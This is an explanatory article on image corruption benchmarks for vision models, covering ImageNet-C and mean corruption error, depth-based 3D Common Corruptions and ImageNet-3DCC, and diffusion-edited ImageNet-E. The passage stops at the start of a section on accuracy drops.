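# Image corruption benchmarks built from scene depth and generative models

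## Pixel-space corruption benchmarks and what they leave out

An image corruption benchmark is a set of test images used to measure how well a vision model handles images that are worse than, or different from, those it was trained on. Researchers usually make one by taking correctly labeled photographs ("goldfinch", "fire engine"), using a program to add noise, blur or artificial fog, and counting how often the model still identifies the object. Such a change is called a *corruption*, a term that assumes the correct label stays the same even if the image looks worse.

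Cameras on cars and factory lines work in rain, at dusk and with dirty lenses, while most training photographs are clear. Researchers build corruption benchmarks because naturally degraded test images are expensive to obtain. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) point out in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* that using natural images means collecting and labeling new ones, whereas a program can corrupt images that already have labels.

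ImageNet-C, the best-known corruption benchmark, dates from 2019 and works in *pixel space*. Its formulas use only the photograph's colour values, without accounting for where an object is, how far away it is or what it is made of. Later benchmarks try to fix this, some by estimating distances in the scene and others by using generative models.

### How ImageNet-C works

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Its common version has 1,000 classes and a validation set of 50,000 images that models do not train on. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) applied 15 corruptions to that validation set. It grouped them into noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and "digital" (contrast changes, elastic stretching, pixelation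 and JPEG compression).

Every corruption comes in five strengths, or *severities*, so each photograph yields 75 corrupted versions and the benchmark contains 3.75 million images. Each severity is a parameter setting. In the adapted corruption code that the Python library YAMLE distributes, Gaussian noise on a full-size image has a standard deviation of 0.08 at severity 1 and 0.38 at severity 5, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Defocus blur spreads each pixel over a disc whose radius grows from 3 pixels at severity 1 to 10 at severity 5.

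In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured how much each severity level changes an image and found that the steps are uneven, even within one corruption family. "Severity 3" of one corruption can be a much larger distortion than "severity 3" of another. They also show that the five steps of "Gaussian blur" in one piece of software do not match the five steps in another.

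Hendrycks and Dietterich also say that researchers should not train models on the benchmark's 15 corruptions, since a model trained on them will look more robust than it is. Researchers may train on anything else, and can use four extra corruptions, such as speckle noise and lens spatter, for tuning. The benchmark measures average performance under ordinary corruptions, unlike work on adversarial examples, where an attacker looks for the small change that does the most damage to one particular model.

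### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions do far more harm than others, so a plain average of error rates would say little about any one of them. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, on the same images. For fog, with E1 to E5 as the error rates at the five severities:

CE(fog) = (E1 + E2 + E3 + E4 + E5 for the model) / (E1 + E2 + E3 + E4 + E5 for AlexNet)

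The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by construction.

Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassifies 81.9% of the foggy images and ResNet-50, a widely used later network, misclassifies about 54%, a ratio of 54 / 81.9, or 66%. On the brightness corruption, the error rates are 56.5% for AlexNet and about 32% for ResNet-50, a ratio of 57%. If fog and brightness were the only two corruptions, ResNet-50's mCE would be the average of these ratios, 61.5. Its mCE over all 15 corruptions is 76.7.

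Part of this improvement comes from ResNet-50 being the better classifier, since it gets 23.9% of the clean photographs wrong, against AlexNet's 43.5%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also report the relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error first to measure only the error that corruption adds. Fog adds 30 points of error for ResNet-50 and 38 for AlexNet, a ratio of 79%. Across all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has a relative mCE of 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100. The published figures imply that corruption adds an average of about 37 points of error for ResNet-50 and 35 for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two networks.

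The choice of score can reverse a ranking even before the images are made more realistic. On ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better, VGG-19 beats AlexNet on mCE (88.9) but clearly loses to it on relative mCE (122.9). Larger models did improve on both scores, with ResNeXt-101 reaching 62.2 and 80.1. The benchmark is still used for new models. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a score of 19.6 for its image encoder, against 24.1 for DINOv2. Those figures come from a simple classifier on top of a frozen encoder, so they are better for comparing encoders with each other than with the networks of 2019.

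### What the pixels leave out

ImageNet-C applies the same motion blur to everything in an image, regardless of distance. In a real photograph taken from a moving train, a fence two metres from the window smears into stripes while a church on the horizon stays sharp, because near things cross the field of view faster than far ones. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (Kar, Yeo and colleagues, 2022) uses uniform motion blur as its example of a corruption that a real camera is unlikely to produce. ImageNet-C's defocus blur also ignores depth. Its disc filter softens the fence and the church equally, whereas a real lens focused on one blurs the other.

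The lack of depth information is an even bigger problem for fog. In uniform fog, the light that reaches the camera from an object falls off exponentially with distance, so if half of it survives ten metres, a quarter survives twenty. The ImageNet-C code doesn't use distance. It generates a random cloud texture, adds it to the photograph and rescales the brightness. The thickest patch may therefore cover a dog in the foreground while the hills behind it stay clear.

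The other weather and lighting effects also ignore the scene's three-dimensional structure. The brightness corruption adds the same constant to the brightness of every pixel, without modeling a light source or shadows. The snow corruption lays white streaks over a paler version of the image, but doesn't add snow to surfaces such as roofs.

Filters of this kind also cannot change an object's background or material. A program has to separate a dog from a lawn and generate a beach to move the dog there, and it has to replace a ceramic teapot's surface while keeping its shape to make the teapot wooden. Such *nuisance shifts*, changes in something other than the object's class, are common in the world but absent from ImageNet-C.

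Evidence from pixel-space corruptions alone is mixed on whether the omission matters for testing. Laugros and colleagues cite earlier findings that robustness to synthetic blur predicts robustness to real blur very well, and others that robustness to the usual synthetic corruptions does not predict robustness to natural shifts. They also sorted 40 synthetic corruptions into six groups, according to whether training on one corruption helped against another. Across 21 models, the drops in accuracy under two corruptions had an average correlation of 0.67 when the corruptions came from the same group and 0.10 when they came from different groups, so a model that handles blur well may be no better than other models at handling colour changes.

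They then built thousands of small benchmarks out of these corruptions and compared them with ObjectNet, which contains real photographs of objects in odd positions and against varied backgrounds. Benchmarks of six corruptions from only two groups had an average correlation of 0.695 with ObjectNet, compared with 0.757 for those with one corruption from each of the six groups. This modest gain came from variety alone, with no added realism. A newer benchmark that predicts real failures better than ImageNet-C may therefore do so partly because it covers more kinds of change.

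### Depth maps

The missing distances can come from a *depth map*, a grid the same size as the photograph in which each cell holds the distance from the camera to whatever is visible at that pixel. People often display it as a greyscale image, with near things light and far things dark.

Some datasets include depth measured by laser scanners or other sensors. ImageNet does not, so a neural network has to estimate depth from each single photograph, using cues a person would use, such as relative size, perspective, and which objects cover others. Kar and colleagues used one such network, MiDaS. It estimates relative depth, so its output shows that a fence is in front of a church but does not by itself give the distance to either in metres.

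A program can use a depth map to thicken fog or widen blur pixel by pixel. But the map covers only visible surfaces, so if the simulated camera moves sideways, gaps open behind foreground objects and the program has to guess what fills them. Errors in the estimated depth also carry over into the effect, for instance as a rim of clear air around a dog's ears.

### How a diffusion model makes a picture, and how it edits one

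A *diffusion model* generates images by removing noise step by step. During training, a program mixes a photograph x with random noise n:

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n

When a is close to 1, the photograph is almost intact, and when a is close to 0, only static remains. A neural network is trained on a very large number of captioned pictures to predict n from the noisy image, the noise level and the caption.

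Generation starts from pure noise rather than a photograph. The network predicts the noise, the program removes part of it, and the slightly cleaner image goes back into the network, typically for tens of rounds. The prediction depends on the caption, so each round moves the image towards something the caption would fit. Most systems strengthen this effect by computing the prediction with and without the caption and exaggerating the difference. Many also work on a compressed form of the image and expand it at the end. Different starting noise gives a different image for the same caption, so one caption can produce a thousand different pictures of dogs, though nothing in the procedure checks that each one shows a dog.

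The usual first step in editing a real photograph with this process is *inversion*, which finds the static from which the model would reproduce the photograph. If the sampler has no random element, the same static and caption always produce the same image, and the steps can run backwards. The program starts from the photograph and adds the predicted noise, round by round, until it reaches that static. The user then changes the caption from "a dog on grass" to "a dog in snow" and runs the model forward again. The static holds much of the original layout, so the dog may keep its place and pose while the lawn turns white.

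Recovering the original photograph takes some luck because inversion is only approximate. Small errors build up over the rounds, and exaggerating the caption's influence makes them larger, so a photograph can come back slightly altered even when the caption has not changed. Editing methods add constraints to preserve the picture, for example by reusing the network's internal record of which word governed which region. Another technique avoids inversion by masking the object, leaving its pixels unchanged and having the model paint everything around them.

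### Three routes to a more realistic test image

The most conservative approach keeps the original photograph and computes the corruption from scene geometry, replacing a formula that ignores distance with one that includes it. ImageNet-3DCC, for example, derives blur and fog from estimated depth. The results are repeatable, and a user can adjust the strength through a physical quantity such as the thickness of the fog. The range of possible changes is narrow, since this approach cannot turn a lawn into a beach.

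Editing a photograph with a generative model widens the range of changes a benchmark can test and keeps a real image for comparison. The aim is a *counterfactual image*, a version of the photograph in which only one attribute differs. If a classifier recognises a dog on grass but misses the same dog in snow, the snow probably caused the error. That inference depends on the edit changing nothing else. If the edit also lengthened the dog's snout, either change could be the cause.

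A text-to-image model can produce any number of images of a wooden teapot at the bottom of a swimming pool, without anyone having to find or photograph one. These images have no original photograph to compare against, and each label is just the word used in the prompt. Generated images also differ from photographs in ways unrelated to the object's material or setting, so the model being tested may do worse even on generated teapots in plain kitchens. A tester has to measure this *real-synthetic gap* before attributing errors to the swimming pool.

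### Rankings and labels

The value of added realism depends partly on whether it changes which models come out best. Someone choosing between models needs their order more than their exact error rates, so a new benchmark adds little to that choice if it gives the same order as ImageNet-C, as measured by rank correlation. *Failure or Drift?* (2026) takes this approach for SLAM, the software with which a moving camera maps its surroundings and locates itself. It compares synthetic with real corruptions by how methods fail and how they rank, without assuming that the errors will be equal. It also cites findings from image segmentation in which agreement was close overall but there were mismatches on particular corruptions, which a single correlation for a whole benchmark can hide.

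Corrupted images may also no longer match their labels. ImageNet-C copies each photograph's label onto all 75 corrupted versions, but Hendrycks and Dietterich did not test how many of them people can still recognise. The labels are less reliable at the highest severity. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that steer a model's internal image representations, leaves out severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. Generative models can also produce an *out-of-class image*, which clearly shows something other than the labelled object. If the prompt asked for a wolf and the picture shows a husky, a model that correctly answers "husky" is marked wrong.

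## 3D Common Corruptions: blur, fog and lighting computed from scene depth

3D Common Corruptions (3DCC) is a set of 20 image corruptions that Kar and colleagues published in 2022 to test vision models on blur, fog and lighting that fit the scene's three-dimensional shape. Seventeen of the 20 use information about that shape. The other three imitate faults in a camera's sensor or colour encoding, which are common but missing from ImageNet-C.

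The corruptions differ in how much a program has to know about the scene. For some of them a depth map is enough. Others need a *mesh*, a model of the scene's surfaces as a net of small triangles, which usually comes from a 3D scan. A depth map stops at whatever the camera sees first, while a mesh can also contain the back of the sofa and the wall behind it. Sorted by input, the 20 corruptions that Kar and colleagues list are:

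| Input | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Image only | low-light noise, ISO noise, colour quantization |
| Image and depth map | near focus, far focus, XY-motion blur, Z-motion blur, fog 3D, and three video faults (average bit rate compression, constant rate factor compression, bit error) |
| 3D mesh | flash, shadow, multi-illumination, field of view, camera roll, camera pitch, view jitter, occlusion, scale |

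The image-only corruptions work much like those in ImageNet-C. Low-light noise darkens the photograph, then adds photon noise, from the uneven arrival of light, and electronic noise, from the camera's circuitry. ISO noise keeps the photon noise fixed and varies the electronic noise. Colour quantization stores each colour with fewer bits, so a smooth sky breaks up into bands.

Kar and colleagues first applied their corruptions to Taskonomy, a set of indoor photographs with 3D scans. They corrupted 16,000 test images with 14 corruptions at five severities, producing about 1.1 million images. The other six corruptions change the viewpoint or an object's visibility, so grading them by five severities makes little sense. For these, they rendered 32,000 images from Replica, a set of scanned rooms, and smoothly varied quantities such as the roll angle.

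### Refocusing in layers

Near focus and far focus imitate a lens with a wide aperture, which can keep only part of a scene sharp. The program works in four steps:

1. It divides the depth map into ranges, so that the image separates into layers, such as a fence, a bush and a distant church.
2. It picks the region that stays sharp, in the near part of the scene for near focus and in the far part for far focus.
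3. It uses a simple camera model to compute how much to blur each of the other layers, given its distance from the sharp one.
4. It blurs each layer separately and stacks the layers again, with soft edges that let some of the layer behind show through.

In an ordinary lens, the width of the blur is roughly proportional to the difference between 1/(focus distance) and 1/(object distance), not to distance itself. If the lens focuses on a fence at 2 metres, this difference is 0.25 for a bush at 4 metres and 0.49 for a church at 100 metres, so the church is only about twice as blurred as the bush.

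Layers save computation because the program applies one blur filter per layer instead of a different one for every pixel. They also round off the depth, so blur increases in steps along a long wall that extends away from the camera through several layers.

### Motion blur from a point cloud

To imitate the blur from a camera that moves while its shutter is open, the program first turns the photograph into a *point cloud* by placing each pixel's colour along its line of sight at the distance given in the depth map. It then renders the cloud from a series of positions along a short camera path and combines the views into one image, much as a real sensor collects light throughout the exposure.

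The effect of distance follows from the geometry. If the camera moves sideways by s metres, a point at distance d shifts across the image by

shift in pixels = f · s / d

where f is the camera's focal length, measured in pixels. Suppose f is 1,000 and the camera moves 1 centimetre. A fence post at 2 metres then smears across 5 pixels, while a church at 500 metres moves by 0.02 pixels and stays sharp.

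XY-motion blur simulates a camera moving sideways or up and down. In Z-motion blur, the camera moves mainly forwards or backwards, so points in the image move away from its centre or towards it, and points nearer the camera move further. The closest equivalent in ImageNet-C is zoom blur, which enlarges the whole photograph by the same factor regardless of depth.

Moving the simulated camera opens gaps behind foreground objects. Kar and colleagues fill these gaps using a method from earlier work on turning single photographs into videos with a moving camera. Part of each blurred outline is therefore a guess, though the guessed strip is narrow when the camera path is short.

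For each of the three video corruptions, the program renders a short video from one photograph, damages it, and keeps a single frame. Two of them compress the video with the H.265 standard and differ only in whether they aim for an average data rate or a constant level of quality. The third introduces transmission errors.

### Fog that thickens with distance

For fog, 3DCC uses a standard optical model:

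I(x) = R(x) · t(x) + A · (1 − t(x)),  with t(x) = exp(−β · d(x))

Here x is a pixel, R is the clear image and I is the foggy one. A is the *atmospheric light*, the brightness of the fog itself, and d is the distance from the camera to the object shown at x. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera, and the coefficient β sets how thick the fog is. The formula for t holds for uniform fog.

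With β = 0.05 per metre, t is exp(−0.5), or 0.61, at 10 metres, and exp(−5), or 0.007, at 100 metres. In fog with brightness 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, a dark tree trunk with brightness 0.2 appears at 0.2 × 0.61 + 0.9 × 0.39, or about 0.47, at 10 metres. At 100 metres it appears at 0.90 and is indistinguishable from the fog by eye. A wall with the same brightness as the fog looks the same at any distance.

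Fog reduces contrast. If two neighbouring surfaces are equally far away, the fog term is the same for both and the difference between them shrinks by the factor t. Meteorologists often define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which for this fog is about 60 metres. One could therefore measure β on a real road, unlike the severity settings of ImageNet-C's fog.

The fog model is still simplified. It leaves out drifting banks of fog, halos around headlights, and the way droplets soften outlines when they scatter light. 3DCC also applies only one corruption at a time, whereas a camera on a foggy evening would probably lengthen its exposure, so motion blur and sensor noise would accompany the fog.

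### Lights, viewpoints and hidden objects

For the lighting corruptions, Kar and colleagues use Blender, a free 3D graphics program, to add lamps to the mesh and compute the lighting on each surface as seen from the camera. Flash places the lamp at the camera, so near objects are bright and the far end of the room stays dim. Shadow places lamps at random positions outside the camera's view, where furniture can block the light and cast shadows. Multi-illumination uses several lamps with different positions and strengths.

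Blender can also use the mesh to render the room again with a tilted camera or a wider lens. View jitter moves the camera very slightly to test whether a model's predictions change between nearly identical views.

Occlusion and scale apply to a particular object, so the mesh needs labels that mark which surfaces belong to, say, the fridge or the couch. For occlusion, the program finds a viewpoint from which something else in the room hides part of the object, such as a plant in front of the fridge. Earlier tests erased random patches of the image. Kar and colleagues tried the corruption on two models that outline and name objects, and measured how much the predicted region overlapped with the true one. One model outlined a fridge as well with half of it hidden as with all of it visible, but its outline of a couch got steadily worse as more of the couch was hidden. A single occlusion score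 would average over differences between objects.

### Matching the severities to ImageNet-C

The five severities of 3DCC are meant to line up with those of ImageNet-C. If 3D blur at severity 3 were simply stronger than pixel-space blur at severity 3, a higher error rate would reveal nothing about realism. Kar and colleagues match the two using the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), a measure of how closely a changed image resembles the original. It compares small windows at the same position in both images:

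SSIM = [(2·μ₁·μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)] × [(2·σ₁₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

The μ terms are the average brightness of each of the two windows. The σ² terms are their variances, which measure contrast, and σ₁₂ is their covariance, which measures whether they share the same pattern of light and dark. The small constants C₁ and C₂ prevent division by zero. An image's score is the average over its windows, and two identical images score 1.

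Some 3D corruptions, such as motion blur, have a direct counterpart in ImageNet-C. Kar and colleagues adjust these so that the average SSIM over all images is the same in both benchmarks at each severity. For corruptions without a counterpart, they choose increasingly strong settings that stay in a similar SSIM range.

This equalises the average visible change, but the damage can still affect different parts of the image. Fog multiplies the contrast in a window by t, so the second factor of the SSIM becomes 2t / (1 + t²), ignoring C₂. In the fog worked out above, that factor is 0.89 for windows showing things at 10 metres and about 0.01 for windows showing things at 100 metres. A photograph split evenly between the two would average 0.45, and so would one with a flat haze that leaves 24% of the contrast in every window. Leaving the brightness factor aside, the two images have the same SSIM,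 although a dog 10 metres away keeps 61% of its contrast in the fog and 24% in the haze.

Corruptions at matched severities are thus not equally hard for a model or a person. Because the matching uses an average over all images, a corruption can also ruin some photographs and barely change others. Becker, Weiss and colleagues found that the severity steps within ImageNet-C are uneven, so the steps of a corruption matched to them are uneven too.

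### How close the images come to real ones

Photographs with real blur and reliable labels are scarce, so Kar and colleagues used Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual effects program, as a stand-in for a real camera. They took images from Hypersim, a collection of photorealistic computer-generated interiors with exact depth, and produced 200 near-focused and far-focused images with both their own method and After Effects. They then ran one model, which predicts *surface normals* (the direction each visible surface faces), on both versions and compared its errors image by image.

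The errors had a correlation of 0.80. Some of that could be because hard scenes are hard under any corruption, so Kar and colleagues also compared the After Effects errors with those under ImageNet-C's defocus blur and under shot noise, a corruption they picked at random. Both correlations were clearly lower. The layered method therefore reproduces something specific to refocusing that uniform blur misses. However, the reference images were also synthetic, and the test covered only refocusing, so it gives no evidence about the fog, flash or motion blur.

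In a second check, Kar and colleagues tested how much is lost when a neural network predicts the depth. They generated 1,280 corrupted Replica images with three of the corruptions, using both the true depth and depth predicted by MiDaS, a network that had not been trained on Replica. The surface-normal model's errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.79, which they took as evidence that predicted depth is good enough.

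That is reasonable for overall trends, but a correlation of 0.79 means that one set of errors accounts for only about 62% of the variation in the other, so results on individual images can differ considerably. Replica also contains only rooms, with flat walls and solid furniture. ImageNet has many images of subjects such as birds in branches and dogs with ragged fur, where depth is harder to estimate at the outlines, and the check did not cover such images.

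Kar and colleagues also tested whether the 3D corruptions duplicate those in ImageNet-C. For a subset of corruptions from both benchmarks, they measured how much each one changed the surface-normal model's predictions on each image, then correlated these changes for every pair of corruptions. The average correlation was 0.32 between two ImageNet-C corruptions, 0.28 between two 3DCC corruptions and 0.30 between one of each. They concluded that 3DCC is diverse and overlaps little with ImageNet-C.

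The figures support that, but they also show that using depth does not make the new corruptions a distinct group. A 3DCC corruption differs from an ImageNet-C corruption about as much as two ImageNet-C corruptions differ from each other. Adding the same number of varied pixel-space corruptions might have broadened the test just as much, which fits the finding of Laugros and colleagues that variety alone improves a benchmark.

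### Training on 3D corruptions

A program that corrupts test images can also corrupt training images, a practice known as *data augmentation*. In 2022, Kar and colleagues tried several of its usual forms on networks that predict depth or surface normals, including training with altered textures, adversarial examples and ImageNet-C's corruptions. All of them lowered the error on 3DCC compared with ordinary training, but it stayed well above the ordinary network's error on clean images. Training on a larger and more varied set of images also helped, most of all when the camera tilted or rolled.

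The researchers then trained models on three kinds of 3D corruption that are fast enough to compute during training: refocusing, camera motion and lighting. Refocusing a batch of 128 small images took 0.87 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.54 seconds for uniform defocus blur.

The table gives results for one surface-normal model, a vision transformer that had already been trained on the larger set of images. The first three rows show the average absolute error multiplied by 100. The last row shows the average angle between the predicted and true directions on OASIS, a dataset of ordinary uncorrupted photographs. Lower is better in every row.

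| Test images | No corruption training | ImageNet-C corruptions | ImageNet-C and 3D corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C corruptions | 6.43 | 5.78 | 5.32 |
| 3DCC | 6.13 | 5.94 | 5.42 |
| After Effects refocusing | 7.84 | 6.50 | 4.94 |
| OASIS photographs | 24.42 | 23.67 | 24.65 |

Training on pixel-space corruptions reduced the error on the same kind of corruption by 10%, but the error on 3DCC by only 3%. Adding the 3D corruptions to the training data reduced the 3DCC error by a further 9% and the After Effects error by a further 24%.

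These gains are weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar corruptions than they seem, because the model had trained on refocusing, which is what the After Effects images test. Much of 3DCC also consists of corruption families the model had trained on. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on ImageNet-C's corruptions to avoid this kind of overlap. The After Effects result is still useful because those images came from a different program, whose quirks the model can't have learned.

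The 3D training brought no gain on ordinary photographs. The OASIS error rose from 23.67 to 24.65, about where it had been before any corruption training. Kar and colleagues describe this as greater robustness without a loss on clean images, and they warn that OASIS scores can vary a lot because only scattered points in each photograph have a known answer. An extra round of training that rewarded consistent predictions across related tasks lowered the OASIS error to 23.89 but raised the After Effects error to 5.47. Kar and colleagues also show sharper predictions on YouTube videos and on photographs they took, but give no error figures for either.

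The first column of the table shows that, before any corruption training, the model made slightly larger errors on ImageNet-C's corruptions than on 3DCC, although both used the same Taskonomy photographs. An older convolutional network showed a wider gap, with errors of 8.15 on ImageNet-C's corruptions and 7.08 on 3DCC. At least for this task, the more realistic corruptions were harder on average only after a model had been trained on pixel-space corruptions.

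### ImageNet-3DCC

ImageNet has no meshes, which limits the corruptions that a program can apply to it. In May 2022 Kar and colleagues released ImageNet-3DCC, which applies 12 of the 20 corruptions to the ImageNet validation set using depth estimated by MiDaS. The 12 are flash and the eleven corruptions that need only an image or a depth map. Flash presumably works without a mesh because a lamp at the camera lights only the surfaces the camera can see, and a depth map describes all of them. The missing corruptions are shadow, multi-illumination, the four view changes, occlusion and scale, which include the effects that are hardest to imitate with a filter.

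The missing scale in MiDaS's depth maps brings a further difficulty. Suppose the true distance is k times the predicted one, and k is unknown. The fog equation then becomes

t = exp(−β · k · predicted depth)

and a user who picks a fog strength is choosing the product β · k. The fog still thickens towards the back of the scene, but no one can say that it has a visibility of 60 metres. The motion blur formula has the same gap, since only the ratio of camera movement to distance affects the image. MiDaS's output also has an unknown offset, so even the ratio between two distances in a photograph is uncertain.

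This may be hard to notice within one photograph, but it matters more between photographs. ImageNet has both close-ups of beetles and views of mountain valleys. A program that stretched every depth map to the same range would put as much fog on a leaf 20 centimetres behind the beetle as on the furthest ridge, although in the real fog of the earlier example, 99% of the light would cross those 20 centimetres. Fog 3D on ImageNet is therefore best understood as a loss of contrast that increases with depth, and β loses most of its physical meaning.

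ImageNet-3DCC uses mean corruption error (mCE), as ImageNet-C does, and gives its 12 corruptions equal weight. The effect itself depends on distance in six of them: the two focus changes, the two motion blurs, fog and flash. In the three video faults, depth shapes only the simulated camera path, and the visible damage comes from compression or transmission. The other three ignore depth. Kar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not balance the types of corruption in 3DCC. Judging the effect of scene geometry therefore requires the scores for individual corruptions.

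Kar, Yeo and Zamir (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions for Object Recognition*, reported that the benchmark was challenging for ImageNet models that already had some defence against corruptions, and that it exposed weaknesses ImageNet-C had missed. The models ranked in a similar order on both benchmarks, with a few exceptions. Most of the models were variants of ResNet-50, and their scores are now of historical interest.

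More recent results are sparse. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues added ImageNet-3DCC to the ImageNet corruption table of *RobustBench*, their public leaderboard for robust models, in May 2022, partly because existing models might have become too closely fitted to ImageNet-C. The table still ranks entries by ImageNet-C, so a better result on ImageNet-3DCC does not raise a model's rank. In May 2026 the project's documentation listed 12 models, the newest from 2022. The leader, a vision transformer called DeiT-B, had an accuracy of 67.55%, compared with 39.48% for an ordinary ResNet-50. The first two entries swapped places when Croce and colleagues removed an unnecessary resizing step from their ImageNet corruption tests.

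Researchers still use ImageNet-3DCC as an additional test of new methods. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) includes it alongside ImageNet-C and other corrupted datasets, but uses 100 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000, so its scores aren't comparable to the older ones.

*Later Is Better* (2026) gives accuracies for individual corruptions. It compares two schedules for reducing the number of image patches that a vision transformer processes, which saves computation, and tests them on RobustBench's subset of 5,000 photographs at severity 5. With the reduction spread evenly over the network's layers, two small transformers, DeiT-S and ViT-S, correctly classified 38.72% and 31.34% of the fog 3D images. Shifting the reduction to later layers changed these figures to 38.52% and 31.96%, differences of 10 and 31 images. Both models therefore misclassified more than 60% of the photographs under heavy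 depth-based fog, though they are far from the strongest image models of 2026.

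## ImageNet-E: changing the background, size or position of an object in a real photograph

ImageNet-E is a benchmark that tests whether a classifier still recognises an animal in a photograph after a program has changed the background or the animal's size, position or direction. The "E" stands for "editing". Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited each of 4,352 ImageNet photographs in 11 ways, producing 47,872 images in 373 classes. They wanted images that could have belonged to ImageNet, so that a wrong answer could be attributed to the change rather than to an unfamiliar kind of picture.

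Every edit needs a *mask*, which marks the pixels that belong to the object. The masks come from ImageNet-S, a dataset of masks for ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues kept only animal classes, because animals more often appear in natural settings without clutter and because their diffusion model generated people badly.

### Keeping the object while the background changes

For a background edit, the program works in four steps:

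1. It adds a moderate amount of noise to the photograph, so that the rough layout of the background survives.
2. The diffusion model removes a little of the noise from the whole image.
3. The program takes the original photograph, adds as much noise as the image still contains, and copies the object's pixels from there into the image.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, for 50 rounds in all, until the noise is gone.

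If the mask M is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, step 3 is

new image = M · (original with noise) + (1 − M) · (partly denoised image)

The object's pixels end up almost unchanged because the program restores them in every round. The diffusion model can also fit the background to the object while the picture is still forming, so the seam is less visible than if the program pasted the object in at the end.

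### Steering the complexity of the background

Li and colleagues expected animals to be easier to recognise against simple backgrounds than against complicated ones. To test this, they needed a measure of complexity that could guide the diffusion model. A standard measure of texture counts how often each pair of grey levels occurs in neighbouring pixels, but it can't be used to calculate which small changes to the pixels would raise the score. They therefore used the Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves, from broad gradations to fine detail, and added up the strengths (amplitudes) of all the waves. A bed of gravel scores higher than a clear sky because it contains more strong waves.

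On a half-finished image this sum would mostly measure noise. The program therefore first estimates the clean image, using the same a as in the formula for adding noise:

estimated clean image = (noisy image − √(1 − a) · predicted noise) / √a

It then computes the gradient of the complexity, the direction in which small pixel changes would raise it fastest, and uses it to shift the next denoising step:

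shifted mean = usual mean + λ · variance of the step · gradient

A positive λ (lambda) makes the background busier and a negative one makes it plainer; ImageNet-E uses 20 and −20. The backgrounds became more complex on the grey-level measure, as intended. When Li and colleagues counted only the fine waves, the backgrounds became grainy instead of richer in texture.

One further setting replaces the background with one from a random ImageNet photograph, and another uses a classifier's errors to guide how the background changes, as described below.

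### Size, position and direction

To resize or move an animal, the program first uses an inpainting model to erase it and fill the hole. It then transforms the cut-out animal and inserts it into the empty background using 25 rounds of the same blending procedure.

The size edit makes the animal as large as the frame allows, or makes it cover 10%, 8% or 5% of the image. In an image 224 pixels wide and high, 5% is the area of a square about 50 pixels across. The position edit starts from the 5% version because a large animal has little room to move. The accuracy drop for the position edit therefore includes the effect of shrinking the animal. The direction edit rotates the animal by a random angle.

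### The control condition

Editing an image can lower accuracy even if the new background is harmless. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues introduced an earlier benchmark, ImageNet-9, in *Noise or Signal* (2020). They sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle and insect, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet correctly classified 96.2% of the original photographs, but only 76.3% of those with backgrounds from random classes.

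Accuracy also dropped to 82.3% when each background came from another photograph of the same class, such as a dog placed in front of another dog's background. The model therefore lost 13.9 of the 19.9 points even when the background's class matched the object's. Xiao and colleagues used only the remaining 6.0 points to measure how much the background's class misleads the model.

ImageNet-E's control sets λ to 0. The program adds noise to the photograph and removes it again, with the same mask and number of rounds, but doesn't steer the background. ResNet-50 loses 1.97 points in this control and 13.35 points at λ = 20, so the steering accounts for about 11.4 points of the loss. The paper labels the control "Inver", although the program adds random noise and performs no inversion.

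This control matches only the background edits. A matching control for size and position would erase the animal and put it back unchanged, but none of the 11 edits does this. The closest is the edit that enlarges the animal, on which the ordinary networks lose between 0.6 and 3.5 points. But an enlarged animal covers most of the filled hole, while a small one leaves it exposed, so some of the loss on small animals could come from a badly filled background.

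### Similarity to ImageNet

Li and colleagues compared the edited images with ImageNet using the *Fréchet Inception distance* (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. FID measures how much two sets of images differ, usually a real set and a generated one. A network called Inception converts each image into a list of features. A program then calculates the average μ of these lists for each set, and a covariance matrix C, which records how the features vary together. In the notation of *On the Evaluation of Conditional GANs* (2019), slightly adapted, the distance is

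FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this becomes the squared difference of the averages plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. If the averages are 3 and 5 and the standard deviations 1 and 2, the FID is 4 + 1 = 5. Lower means more similar. Heusel and colleagues showed that FID rises steadily as noise, blur or black rectangles are added to photographs.

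With random backgrounds, ImageNet-E has an FID of 15.57, compared with 34.99 for ImageNet-9. This supports the claim that diffusion editing looks more natural than cutting and pasting, but the two sets also differ in subject matter, since ImageNet-9 includes vehicles and musical instruments. For size changes, the FID was 32.59 with diffusion blending and 50.64 with simple pasting. This is a fairer test of the blending because the edit is the same, but the blended images are still almost as far from ImageNet as those of ImageNet-9. Some of that distance is unavoidable because photographs of very small animals are unusual.

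A known remedy for corrupted images is to recalculate some of a network's internal averages on the test images. This often restores accuracy when a whole set of images looks unfamiliar, but it made no difference on ImageNet-E's busier backgrounds, where ResNet-50 scored 79.34% before and 79.33% after.

### Accuracy drops

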